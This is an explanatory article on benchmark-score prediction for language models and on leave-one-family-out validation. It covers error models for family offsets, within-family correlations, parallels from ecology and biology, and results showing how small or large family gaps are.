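# Leave-one-family-out validation: testing benchmark prediction on unseen model families

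## What benchmark prediction is and how it is tested

Benchmark prediction means estimating a language model's score on a benchmark without running the whole benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. The estimate can come from the model's answers to a few of the questions, from its scores on other benchmarks, or from facts about the model such as its name, size or training data. In each case, researchers first fit a predictor on source models, whose scores on the full benchmark are known, and then use it to estimate the score of a target model.

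Researchers test a predictor's accuracy by setting aside some models whose scores they know, fitting the predictor on the rest, and comparing its estimates with the true scores. They usually choose the held-out models at random. Leave-one-family-out validation is a stricter test in which researchers set aside a whole family of related models at once, such as every model in one developer's series, so that no relative of the target model remains among the source models.

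Researchers predict benchmark scores because testing models can cost thousands of dollars and take days. Developers now publish results on dozens of benchmarks with each release. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, count 40 rows of language benchmarks for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and 43 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Researchers also run the same tests repeatedly during development to compare design variants and checkpoints (saved states of a model in training), and users do more testing after the release to find the model that suits their purpose.

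Agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through each task in many steps and with tools, are especially expensive. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars, and one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. Vision–language models, which take images as well as text, are also expensive to test. A full suite takes hundreds of GPU-hours for one model, according to Ok, Kang and Lee (2026) in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*.

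Prediction is possible because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. Researchers usually put the scores in a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark (or, within a single benchmark, one column per question). *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) builds one from the results of 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Two principal components, weighted combinations of the subject scores, explain 90% of the variance in that table. For example, models that score well on college chemistry usually score well on high-school chemistry too, so the second score adds little information.

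The MMLU table is complete, but tables compiled from developers' announcements are missing most of their scores. For example, Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks in which only 23.3% of the cells have a public score. In such a table, prediction means estimating the missing scores.

### Four kinds of predictor

Predictors differ most in how much information they need about the target model. Some need its answers to a sample of the benchmark's questions. Suppose a new model answers 50 of a test's 1,000 questions and gets 30 right, including several hard ones. The plain estimate of its score on the full test is 60%. But if the source models that got the same 30 right scored about 68% on the full test, a fitted predictor will give an estimate closer to 68%.

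Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, split this task into two stages. First one chooses *n* of the benchmark's *N* questions. Then one fits a function *f* such that

*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ≈ (*y*₁ + … + *y*_N) / *N*,

where the *x* values are a model's marks on the chosen questions and the *y* values are its marks on all of them. For the source models both sides are known, so ordinary regression can find *f*. In one of their standard settings there are 30 source models and the chosen questions make up 5% of the benchmark.

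Other predictors use the target model's scores on other benchmarks. A new model might have scored 70% on a science test and 40% on a mathematics test, but have no coding result yet. If source models with similar scores on those two tests got about 55% in coding, 55% is a reasonable estimate for the new model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a predictor of this kind, BenchPress, which accepts any combination of known and missing scores. They hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. Smola instead picks a few benchmarks to run on every new model and predicts its scores on the rest by linear regression.

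Sampled answers and scores on other benchmarks are both own scores, meaning results of the target model itself. A predictor can also work without own scores and use only the model's name, description or lineage. For example, if two fine-tuned versions of a model score 52% and 56%, one might guess 54% for a third version before testing it. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) proposes a similar method. It estimates a new model's result on a question from the results of related models, on the grounds that fine-tuned and merged models inherit the performance of their base models.

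Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 what fraction of a benchmark's questions a named system would answer correctly. Given the system's name and five sample questions, Claude put two systems in the right order for 81.7% of pairs. Adding the provider, the release date and other details raised that only to 82.0%. All the systems came out before Claude's training cutoff, so these figures apply to systems it could have come across in training. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) instead keeps the model fixed and tries to predict how it will do on a new benchmark from a written description of that benchmark.

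The last kind of predictor uses only the model's size, its training data or its training curve. For example, if a developer's models score 30%, 40% and 50% with each doubling of the computing power spent on training, a straight line through these points gives 60% for the next doubling. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a more careful version, a power law that links the training budget to the logarithm of accuracy, and checks it on 130 experiments. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead extrapolates a training run. It predicts later accuracy from the accuracies of earlier checkpoints and the model's losses on individual tokens (the pieces of text that the model processes), with a mean error of 1.99% on 66 tasks. Because the earlier accuracies come from the same model, this method is similar to those that use a model's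 own scores. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) lets its scaling law differ between families, because a single law for all of them overlooks systematic differences.

### What counts as a model family

A model family is a group of models with a common origin. The simplest case is a series in several sizes, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL with 2, 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Successive versions of one product, such as InternVL2, InternVL2.5, InternVL3 and InternVL3.5, also form a family. So do a base model and its fine-tunes, which are versions that someone has trained further for a purpose. Ok and colleagues produced as many as a dozen fine-tunes at a time from one model, Qwen2-VL-2B, varying little more than the learning rate.

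The boundaries of a family are less clear. In the list of 30 vision–language models that Ok and colleagues used, every Qwen generation belongs to one family, while Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 count as two. LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B builds on a Qwen2 language model but is listed under the LLaVA-OneVision family. Removing the Qwen family by these labels would therefore leave a closely related model in the data.

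Other studies define families differently. Bowyer and colleagues use the family names from a public leaderboard, where "google" covers a whole company and "ibm-granite" one product line. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) treats each developer as a family, which gives 10 groups for 34 models. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) uses a narrower definition and groups only related configurations of one base model. Its 354 configurations fall into 316 groups, so most groups have a single member and holding one out usually removes only one configuration. The definition of a family can change the measured error, so a family result is hard to interpret without it.

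### Four ways to hold models out

The table below lists nine invented models in three families (Alder, Birch and Cedar). Birch 8B Code is another company's fine-tune of Birch 8B. The last four columns mark the rows that each test removes before fitting the predictor.

| Model | Released | Score (%) | Random-model split | Leave-one-family-out (Birch round) | Release-date split | Capability extrapolation |
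|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 7B | Jan 2025 | 48 | | | | |
| Alder 70B | Jan 2025 | 66 | removed | | | |
| Alder 2 7B | Sep 2025 | 59 | | | removed | |
| Birch 8B | Mar 2025 | 52 | | removed | | |
| Birch 8B Code | Jun 2025 | 55 | removed | removed | | |
| Birch 80B | Mar 2025 | 71 | | removed | | removed |
| Cedar Mini | May 2025 | 44 | removed | | | |
| Cedar | Oct 2025 | 74 | | | removed | removed |
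| Cedar Max | Nov 2025 | 81 | | | removed | removed |

A random-model split holds out randomly chosen rows, each of which is one model. In this example, the split held out one model from each of the three families, so each held-out model still had two relatives among the source models. Researchers normally repeat the random draw several times and average the errors.

Leave-one-family-out validation holds out one model family in each round. In the Birch round, the predictor learns only from Alder and Cedar models. The Alder and Cedar rounds work the same way, so the researchers end up with a prediction for all nine models, each made by a predictor fitted without that model's family. The family gap is the accuracy lost in moving from the random-model split to this test. Removing a model's row means removing it from the fitting data. If the predictor needs the target's own scores, Birch 80B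 still answers its 50 sample questions, but the predictor doesn't have the full record of Birch 80B or of any other Birch model.

A release-date split holds out models released after a cut-off date. A cut-off at the start of September 2025 holds out the three newest models but leaves older models from the same families available for prediction, as they would be in real use. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use a different cut-off for each target, predicting each of 27 models from only the models released before it.

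Capability extrapolation asks for predictions above the range of the source models. In the toy table, this test holds out the three best models, and the predictor has to estimate scores of 71% or more from models that scored at most 66%. Bowyer and colleagues tested on the top 30% of models on each benchmark and drew their source models from the bottom 50% or the bottom 70%. Relatives of a held-out model can remain among the source models, as Birch 8B does when Birch 80B is held out. A new release may be newer, stronger and from an unknown family all at once, and none of the four tests alone covers that combination.

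Random splits are common. Ok and colleagues, for example, look for a small set of questions that ranks models in the same order as the full suite. They choose the questions using 15 of their 30 models, check the ranking on the other 15, and repeat this over 20 random splits. They also run one chronological split, using the 15 oldest models to choose the questions. Ten of the 30 models are Qwen models, and a random split would put all ten in the held-out half only about once in 10,000 tries. A held-out Qwen model therefore almost always has other Qwen models among those used to choose the questions, which can make the method look better than it would on a model from an unseen family.

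Researchers guard against duplicates. When Bowyer and colleagues have run a model at two temperature settings (which control the randomness of its answers), they never put one run in the fitting data and the other in the test data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep one row per model for a similar reason. Both rules still allow a model to be in the fitting data while its sibling or successor is in the test data.

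### Measures of error

Suppose the predictor in the Birch round predicts 55, 57 and 61 for the three models that scored 52, 55 and 71. Its errors are 3, 2 and 10 points.

- The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, here 5 points.
- The median absolute error is the middle one when they stand in order of size, here 3 points.
- The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared miss, here 6.1 points, and it gives large misses extra weight.
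- R² compares the squared errors with those of a constant guess at the mean score: 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the constant, and a negative value is worse.
- Kendall's tau measures whether the predicted ranking agrees with the true one, from 1 for full agreement to −1 for a complete reversal; a tau of 0.8 means that 10% of the pairs are in the wrong order.

In the example, tau is 1, although the estimate for the best model is 10 points too low. A predictor can be good enough for choosing between models even if its score estimates are poor. Some studies instead report Spearman's rank correlation, which is the correlation between the two lists of ranks.

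R² compares a method's squared error with that of a constant guess, but papers use different constants. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use the mean of the scores to predict, while Smola uses the mean score of the source models. For the three Birch models, the first definition gives an R² of 0.46 and the second gives 0.51.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos prefer the median error to the mean because a few large misses would dominate a mean. The choice matters more in a family test, because a predictor that fails on a new family may fail on all its members. If it missed every Alder and Cedar model by 2 points and every Birch model by 10, the median error over the nine models would be 2 points, the mean 4.7 and the root mean squared error 6.

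## Why relatives in the training data make a predictor look better

A predictor tends to overestimate all the models in a family or underestimate them all. Relatives share training data, an architecture or a base model, and anything unusual in these affects the whole family's scores. Suppose Birch's developer trained on far more code than its rivals did. A predictor fitted only on Alder and Cedar models might then underestimate Birch 8B by 6 points on a coding benchmark, and Birch 8B Code, which builds on Birch 8B, by 8. It would probably underestimate Birch 80B too. If its source models had included the two smaller Birch models, the predictor could have corrected for this.

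A random-model split usually leaves such relatives in place, so it measures the error after the correction. That error is the right figure for predicting the next Birch model, but it is too low for predicting a new developer's first model.

### The family offset

A simple model of the errors shows how large the effect can be. Take a predictor fitted without any relative of the target, and write its error (the true score minus the predicted one) as

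*e* = *b* + *u*.

Here *b* is the family offset, which all members of the family share, and *u* is the part peculiar to the target. Both average zero over many families, they are independent, and they have variances τ² and σ². Two members of a family have *b* in common and nothing else, so the correlation between their errors is

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The within-family correlation, ρ, measures how similar the predictor's errors are for models in the same family. At ρ = 0, relatives have nothing in common beyond what the predictor already accounts for, while at ρ = 1, the predictor makes the same error on all of them.

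Without relatives, the predictor has no information about either part, and its expected squared error is τ² + σ². Now add *k* relatives to the source models. Their true scores are known, so their average error gives an estimate of *b*. The estimate is imperfect, because it also contains the average of the relatives' individual parts, which has variance σ²/*k*. The best correction therefore multiplies the average error by *k*τ²/(*k*τ² + σ²), which shrinks it towards zero. The remaining uncertainty about *b* has variance τ²σ²/(*k*τ² + σ²). The relatives give no information about the target's individual part, so the expected squared error becomes

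σ² + τ²σ² / (*k*τ² + σ²).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the errors have a total standard deviation of 5 points and ρ is 0.7. Then τ² is 17.5 and σ² is 7.5. The typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is 5.0 points with no relatives and about 3.6 with one. If that relative scored 6 points above its prediction, the best correction raises the target's prediction by 4.2. With four relatives the typical error is 3.0, and no number of relatives can reduce it below about 2.7, because the individual part remains. Most of the benefit comes from the first relative, so a split that leaves just one relative in the training data still hides much of the family gap.

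The gap also depends heavily on ρ. With the same total standard deviation but ρ = 0.2, four relatives reduce the typical error only from 5.0 to 4.7 points.

The formula assumes that the predictor makes the best possible use of the target's relatives. A predictor can benefit from these relatives even without family labels. A method that selects the source models most similar to the target will often pick its siblings, and a flexible regression can learn a pattern of scores that occurs in only one family. But that pattern may not hold in other families, and then the predictor's error on a new family can exceed the 5.0 points in the example.

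### When the target has scores of its own

Good own scores can nearly replace relatives. In the example, suppose the predictor also sees a measurement of the target's deviation *e*, with independent noise of variance ν. The two sources of information combine by adding inverse variances. If *V* is the expected squared error before the measurement, the error afterwards is

*V*ν / (*V* + ν).

With ν = 5, the typical error falls to about 2.0 points without relatives and 1.8 points with four relatives. The gap between the two shrinks from 2 points to about a quarter of a point.

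A score with a noise variance of 5 is quite precise, though. For a model that gets 60% of a large benchmark right, a random sample of *n* questions gives a score with variance 60 × 40 / *n*, so a variance of 5 requires about 480 questions. Fifty questions give a variance of 48. The table shows typical errors in points for both cases.

| Relatives among the source models | No own scores | 50 random questions | 480 random questions |
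|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

With 50 questions, relatives still make a substantial difference. The middle column is a rough guide at best, because predictors that choose their 50 questions well can get more information from them than from a random sample. The table still shows why a study may find almost no family gap if it gives its predictor many of the target model's own scores, and a large gap if it gives none.

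Scores on other benchmarks are less direct evidence, because the target may deviate on one benchmark and not on another. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks in a set of 17. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's results on other benchmarks therefore help predict its score, but its family could still be unusually good or bad at one kind of task.

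### How many independent models a table contains

Relatives also make a collection of source models less informative than its size suggests. If *n* models fall into families of *m* members each, the variance of their average error is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be for *n* unrelated models. For estimating a mean, the effective sample size is therefore

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0.7, 100 models in ten families of ten count as about 14 independent models. Collecting more models from the same ten families hardly helps, since 1,000 models, a hundred per family, still count as about 14. Spreading 100 models across fifty families of two raises the count to about 59.

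The same formula applies to the models researchers test a predictor on. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average error has a standard error of 0.5 points over 100 unrelated models, but about 1.4 points over 100 models in ten families. Two or three families could make a predictor look biased or unbiased.

This count applies to estimating a mean, and relatives can be more useful for other purposes. For example, when researchers compare small and large models from one series to see how scores grow with size, the family offset cancels out.

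### How alike related models are

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured correlations within several kinds of family. They were interested in developers who test many variants privately and publish only the best. The more alike the variants are, the less a developer gains by picking the highest score.

They found correlations of 0.44 to 0.65 between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to follow requests. The correlation was about 0.71 for community merges and light fine-tunes, about 0.78 for successive versions of one developer's model, and about 0.90 for a controlled series of checkpoints. To calculate these figures, they marked each model's answer to each question as right or wrong and correlated two models' marks over all the questions together. They did not correlate the errors of a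 benchmark predictor.

Unrelated models also correlate on this measure, because some questions are hard for every model and others are easy for every model. In the data behind the base–instruct figures, pairs of models from different providers had correlations between 0.33 and 0.50. The base and instruct versions of Gemma 7B, at 0.44, were therefore no more alike than some unrelated pairs, but those of Llama 3 8B, at 0.65, were more alike than any unrelated pair.

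A predictor already accounts for what all models have in common, so ρ in the error model corresponds more closely to the similarity left after that is removed. Yang and Chen's figure for version series, 0.778, comes from a dataset in which models with different bases correlate at 0.475. If shared difficulty accounts for that 0.475, the family accounts for (0.778 − 0.475) / (1 − 0.475), or about 0.58, of what is left. This rough conversion suggests that a ρ of 0.7 is fairly high for a version series.

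Correlations between whole scores can be quite different from correlations between answers. Yang and Chen trained five variants of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. Across all the questions, the median correlation between two variants was 0.89. When Yang and Chen randomly redrew the questions, the correlation between the variants' scores averaged over the two benchmarks was only 0.46. GSM8K is small, so chance affects its score more, and it contributed 91% of the variance in the average. The variants were also much less alike on GSM8K than on MMLU. When Yang and Chen instead redrew whole MMLU subjects, such as chemistry or law, the correlation rose to 0.92.

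The same five models therefore give 0.46, 0.89 or 0.92, depending on the question. To estimate ρ for a predictor, researchers have to compute its errors on several models from each of many held-out families.

The similarity of variants also depends on the kind of further training. Yang and Chen produced variants of a larger Qwen2.5 model by preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. These variants had a median correlation of 0.96 over all questions. The method changed the model very little, so a family of such variants contains little more information than one model.

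### Wrong answers in common

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 42% of the time on average, against about 13% for random guesses. Yang and Chen's version-series figure comes from this paper's data.

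Family membership explained part of the agreement between models. In a regression that controlled for accuracy, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement and a shared architecture added 7.6. But on a second leaderboard, with 71 models, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation added about 5.5. Accurate models make similar mistakes even when they come from different developers. A strong model from a new family may therefore be easier to predict than its lack of relatives suggests, provided that the source models include other strong ones.

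Kim and colleagues also found near-duplicates under different names. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Holding out one developer at a time would leave one of these models in the training data when the other is tested, just as holding out models labeled Qwen would leave in LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B.

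*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a new benchmark of grammar and translation, gave a more direct check for blind spots within families. Linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, trying to make models misjudge the grammar. A sentence qualified if it misled at least two of five models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. This rule could be unfair to those models' relatives if models in the same family share blind spots.

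To find out, Burkert and colleagues left out one family at a time when choosing the questions, not when choosing a predictor's source models. For Meta, they kept only the sentences that had misled at least two of the other four models. They then rescored every model and compared the change for Meta's models with the average change for all the others. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect judgement. The best models reach only 0.36 on the full benchmark.

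Meta's models gained 0.113 relative to the rest, DeepSeek's 0.069 and xAI's 0.068. Google's gained only 0.022, and OpenAI's lost 0.014. The xAI result is especially clear because the whole gain went to Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, which had no part in choosing the sentences. Their relative Grok 4.1 Fast, which did take part, isn't on the leaderboard. The gains for Meta and DeepSeek persisted when Burkert and colleagues excluded the models that had taken part.

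The check found that some families share specific weaknesses across versions, but it found little or no evidence of this in others, so using a single ρ for all families is a simplification. This also matters for predictors that use the source models to choose a small set of questions. A set chosen using one Grok model's mistakes may work better for other Grok models than for a model from an unseen family.

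### A family profile across benchmarks

A family can also be better at some kinds of task than its general level would suggest. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns in the principal components of a table of benchmark scores. The first component, which represents general capability, had positive weights on all the benchmarks listed for it and accounted for about half the variance.

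The second component was much smaller. It gave high positive weights to agentic benchmarks such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, which test office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's, including GPT-5.

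With a profile like this, the family offset changes sign from one benchmark to another. A predictor that had learned only general capability from other developers' models would tend to underestimate these Claude models on agentic tasks and overestimate them on hard mathematics. Adding their scores on a mathematics test would not correct the agentic predictions and might make them worse, because a low mathematics score would lower the estimate of general capability. Adding a score on another agentic test would help. A model's own scores can therefore replace its relatives' scores only if they cover the kind of task on which the family is unusual.

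The evidence for this second component is modest, as Epoch AI describes it as borderline significant when compared with components from random data. Epoch AI also filled the many missing scores in the table with values from the five most similar models. For a Claude model, these may often be other Claude models, so filling the gaps this way could have made the family look more uniform than it is.

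### The same problem in other sciences

Ecologists have dealt with related observations for much longer. Animals in one herd behave alike, neighbouring sites have similar plants, and closely related species have similar traits. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) reviews tests that hold out whole groups, which ecologists call block cross-validation.

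In one example, Roberts and colleagues used satellite positions of 43 female elk in Alberta to test a statistical model that predicted which places the elk would use from features of the environment. When they held out random positions, the fitting data still included other positions from the same elk, and the model seemed to perform outstandingly. When they held out whole animals, performance was notably lower and varied much more from one test to the next. The model included a separate term for each elk, so accounting for groups in a model doesn't make a random split a fair test of how it performs on new groups.

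A validation method that reports a larger error is not necessarily more accurate. Roberts and colleagues checked this with 100 simulated landscapes, which let them fit a model on one landscape and measure its true error on the other 99. Random splits greatly underestimated the true error. Holding out large blocks of neighbouring sites gave a much closer estimate, particularly when the held-out sites had environments similar to those in the fitting data.

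Random splits can also lead researchers to choose the wrong method. In another simulation, Roberts and colleagues generated body masses for 50 species as a simple curved function of latitude, plus errors that were similar in related species. They chose among eight regression formulas of increasing complexity. With random splits, they picked the correct formula in at most 18% of the simulations and more often picked one that was too complex, because the extra terms could fit the similarities between relatives. Holding out groups of related species led to much better choices.

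*Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025) found the same bias in data on a plant and a fish. Random splits overstated accuracy by up to 0.16 in AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A flexible method can lose its advantage over a simpler one when relatives of the test cases are kept out of the fitting data. In *Refnd*, Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) predicted how strongly 11,059 antimicrobial peptides act against the bacterium *E. coli*. These peptides are short chains of amino acids that kill microbes or stop their growth. The study compared a linear regression with a small neural network, using the same numerical description of each peptide for both. On random splits, the correlation between predicted and true potency was 0.60 for the regression and 0.66 for the network. When they grouped peptides that shared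 more than half of their sequence and kept relatives of the test peptides out of the fitting data, the correlation fell to 0.52 for the regression and 0.51 for the network.

Lavertu and colleagues matched the size of the fitting sets, so having less data cannot explain the fall. They repeated the comparison with ten different splits, and both methods did worse on the family split every time. The network lost its lead over the regression. The regression's advantage of 0.01 is much smaller than the variation between splits, so the two methods are best treated as equal on new families.

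Lavertu and colleagues also divided the test peptides of one random split by their similarity to the nearest peptide in the fitting data. The network's correlation was 0.73 on the 1,494 peptides with a close relative (at least 80% identical) and 0.50 on the 231 without one (at most 50% identical). The first group was much larger, so it dominated the overall result. On the 231 distant peptides, the regression's correlation was 0.45, slightly below the network's. The network's lead may therefore not depend entirely on relatives, although a difference that small could be chance in so few peptides.

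The drop in accuracy on unseen families can differ greatly between families and between methods. Zablocki, Bugnon and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive benchmarking of large language models for RNA secondary structure prediction*, tested methods that predict how an RNA molecule folds. They used 3,864 molecules from nine families and measured accuracy with F1, which is 1 when a method finds every pair of joined bases and adds no false ones. On random splits, a neural network called sincFold had the highest median, 0.97. Two methods built on RNA language models, ERNIE-RNA and RiNALMo, reached 0.95.

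Zablocki and colleagues then left out each family in turn, and the method that had led on random splits, sincFold, was now well behind. On transfer RNA, sincFold fell to 0.71 while RiNALMo still scored 0.86. On a family of small ribosomal RNAs, sincFold scored 0.46 and ERNIE-RNA scored 0.84. The language models had an advantage because they had already learned from millions of unlabelled RNA sequences, which may have included members of the held-out family.

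On telomerase RNA, sincFold and all the language models scored below 0.15. A classical method based on the physics of folding scored 0.45, although it was far behind the leaders on random splits. An average over the nine families would hide the low scores on telomerase RNA.

Telomerase RNAs are also the longest in the collection, so the methods were tested on a new family and on greater length at once. Roberts and colleagues warn that removing a group can also remove a whole range of conditions from the fitting data, so that the test measures extrapolation as well as the effect of missing relatives. If one developer made all the largest models in a table, leaving out that developer also removes every large model, and the measured family gap will include the extra error from predicting for a size absent from the fitting data.

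## Predicting a full benchmark score from a few of its questions

When a new model has answered only a few of a benchmark's questions, other models' answers can improve the estimate of its full score. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) measured this improvement in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, using 18 tasks from HELM-Lite, a public collection of results. When each target model had answered one question per task, its average mark missed the true score by 29 points on average. Their best predictor, which also used other models' answers, missed by 13. With eight questions per task, the errors were 9 and 7 points, so the other models' answers helped much less.

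### From a few answers to an estimate

The most accurate method in the tests by Bowyer and colleagues is called mRMR++. It starts from a table of which questions each source model got right. The first stage, choosing the questions, follows a rule called minimum redundancy, maximum relevance (mRMR). A question is relevant if its marks are informative about the full scores. A question that every source model gets right has no relevance, while one that only the strong models get right has a lot. A question is redundant if its marks mostly repeat those of questions already on the list. The first choice is the most relevant question. After that, each step adds the question *i* with the highest value of

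*I*(*x*ᵢ, *y*) / (average of *I*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) over the chosen questions *j*),

where *x* stands for the marks on a question and *y* for the full scores. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The resulting questions are mostly of medium difficulty.

The second stage is a regression of the full score on the marks. There are usually more chosen questions than source models, so many different sets of weights would fit the source models perfectly. Ridge regression solves this problem by penalising large weights. mRMR++ uses a variant, kernel ridge regression, that also takes account of pairs of questions. With 30 source models and right-or-wrong marks, its estimate for a target is

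*a*₁(*c*₁ + 1)² + … + *a*₃₀(*c*₃₀ + 1)².

Here *c*₁ is the number of chosen questions that the target and the first source model both got right, and the weights *a* come from the fit. The estimate therefore depends on how much the target's right answers overlap with those of each source model, so including source models from the target's own family could improve it.

Bowyer and colleagues compared mRMR++ with several older methods. One of them, gp-IRT, comes from item response theory, the statistics of exams. It gives each model an ability θ and assumes that the probability of a right answer is

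1 / (1 + exp(−αθ + β)),

where α and β describe the question. Once a few answers have fixed the target's ability, the formula predicts its marks on all the other questions. The final estimate mixes this prediction with a weighted average of the answers themselves.

*Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) groups together questions on which models behave alike. It then runs the target model on one question from each group and weights each answer by the size of its group. The simplest baseline is random sampling, which estimates the full score as the percentage of right answers on randomly chosen questions and needs no source models.

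### Five held-out families

The family test used data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results for 448 models. In the ordinary version of the experiment, Bowyer and colleagues drew 30 source models, chose 10% of each benchmark's questions and predicted the scores of the remaining models. They repeated this with five random draws.

The family test held out a different model family in each of the five draws and predicted only that family's scores. The families were Qwen (58 or 59 models, depending on the benchmark), Google (20), Meta Llama (20), IBM Granite (19) and 01.AI (19). The test used six of the seven benchmarks, omitting ARC-Challenge because many of these models had no results on it.

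The table gives root mean squared errors in points, with 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns are from a separate test that used stronger models and all seven benchmarks.

| Method | Random-model split (6 benchmarks) | Unseen family (6 benchmarks) | Random-model split (7 benchmarks) | Stronger models (7 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ | 1.90 ± 0.05 | 1.92 ± 0.18 | 1.93 ± 0.05 | 11.36 ± 0.21 |
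| gp-IRT | 2.33 ± 0.11 | 2.61 ± 0.19 | 2.35 ± 0.10 | 4.28 ± 0.42 |
| Anchor Points | 4.54 ± 0.32 | 5.43 ± 0.99 | 4.88 ± 0.31 | 11.69 ± 0.73 |
| AIPW | 3.04 ± 0.05 | 3.06 ± 0.16 | 3.02 ± 0.04 | 3.57 ± 0.17 |
| Random sampling | 3.51 ± 0.21 | 3.34 ± 0.25 | 3.54 ± 0.22 | 3.82 ± 0.27 |

The family gap was 0.02 points for mRMR++, far smaller than the uncertainty, and 0.27 points for gp-IRT, or about 12% of the original error.

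Rankings became slightly worse. Kendall's tau for mRMR++ fell from 0.814 ± 0.005 to 0.798 ± 0.025, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 9.3% to 10.1%. Its Spearman correlation fell from 0.939 ± 0.003 to 0.912 ± 0.022. For gp-IRT, tau fell from 0.774 ± 0.012 to 0.738 ± 0.024 and the Spearman correlation from 0.903 ± 0.013 to 0.858 ± 0.020.

The result for mRMR++ does not rule out a modest gap. If the two intervals are independent, the difference in error could be anywhere from about −0.2 to +0.2 points, and 0.2 points is a tenth of the error. This range is probably too narrow, because Bowyer and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling combinations of draw and benchmark, which treats one family's results on six benchmarks as six separate pieces of evidence. A family that is unusual on one benchmark may be unusual on others too, and there were only five families.

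The two tests also used different target models. Random sampling doesn't depend on source models, so it has no true family gap, yet its error fell from 3.51 to 3.34 points. The five families may therefore have been slightly easier to estimate than the whole leaderboard, although chance could also explain the difference. The error of mRMR++ rose from 54% to 57% of random sampling's error, and that of gp-IRT rose from 66% to 78%.

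### Why the gap was so small

One reason is that the predictor used many of the target model's own answers. A tenth of the questions is 54 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and about 1,200 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The error model for family offsets suggests that results from related models add little once the predictor has several hundred of the target's own answers. Four of the six benchmarks supplied fewer than 120 answers, but mRMR++ selects informative questions, so fewer may be enough.

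The other reason is that most targets had few relatives to remove from the source models. If the 30 source models were drawn uniformly at random, a target from a family of 20 would have on average 30 × 19 / 447, or about 1.3, relatives among them, and none in about a quarter of draws. A Qwen model would have about 3.8 on average. These are rough estimates from the family sizes, because Bowyer and colleagues do not report the actual numbers.

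To cover the whole range of ability, Bowyer and colleagues divided the range of full scores into ten equal bins and sampled source models from each. Models with rare scores were therefore more likely to be chosen than in a uniform draw, and a family with many very strong or very weak members would have supplied more than its share.

The ordinary test was therefore already close to a family test for the smaller families. With 336 source models, three quarters of the leaderboard, the same target would have had about 14 from its own family. The gap between the two tests might be larger in that case, but Bowyer and colleagues ran the family test with only 30 source models.

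The researchers treat the family results with caution because models within one family perform more alike than those on the whole leaderboard. They think this is why some weaker methods came closer to mRMR++ in the family test, and they consider their main tests a better guide to choosing a method. The narrower range of scores also affects the averages, which give more weight to benchmarks where the tested models' scores vary little. The weights therefore change when the test moves from the whole leaderboard to one family.

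### Stronger models are much harder to predict

Bowyer and colleagues tested capability extrapolation by using source models from the bottom half of the ranking to predict the scores of the top 30%. The error of mRMR++ was 11.36 points, up from 1.93 on the random-model split, while the error of random sampling stayed near 3.8. When they drew the source models from the bottom 70%, which left no gap in ability between source models and targets, the error of mRMR++ was still 8.58 points.

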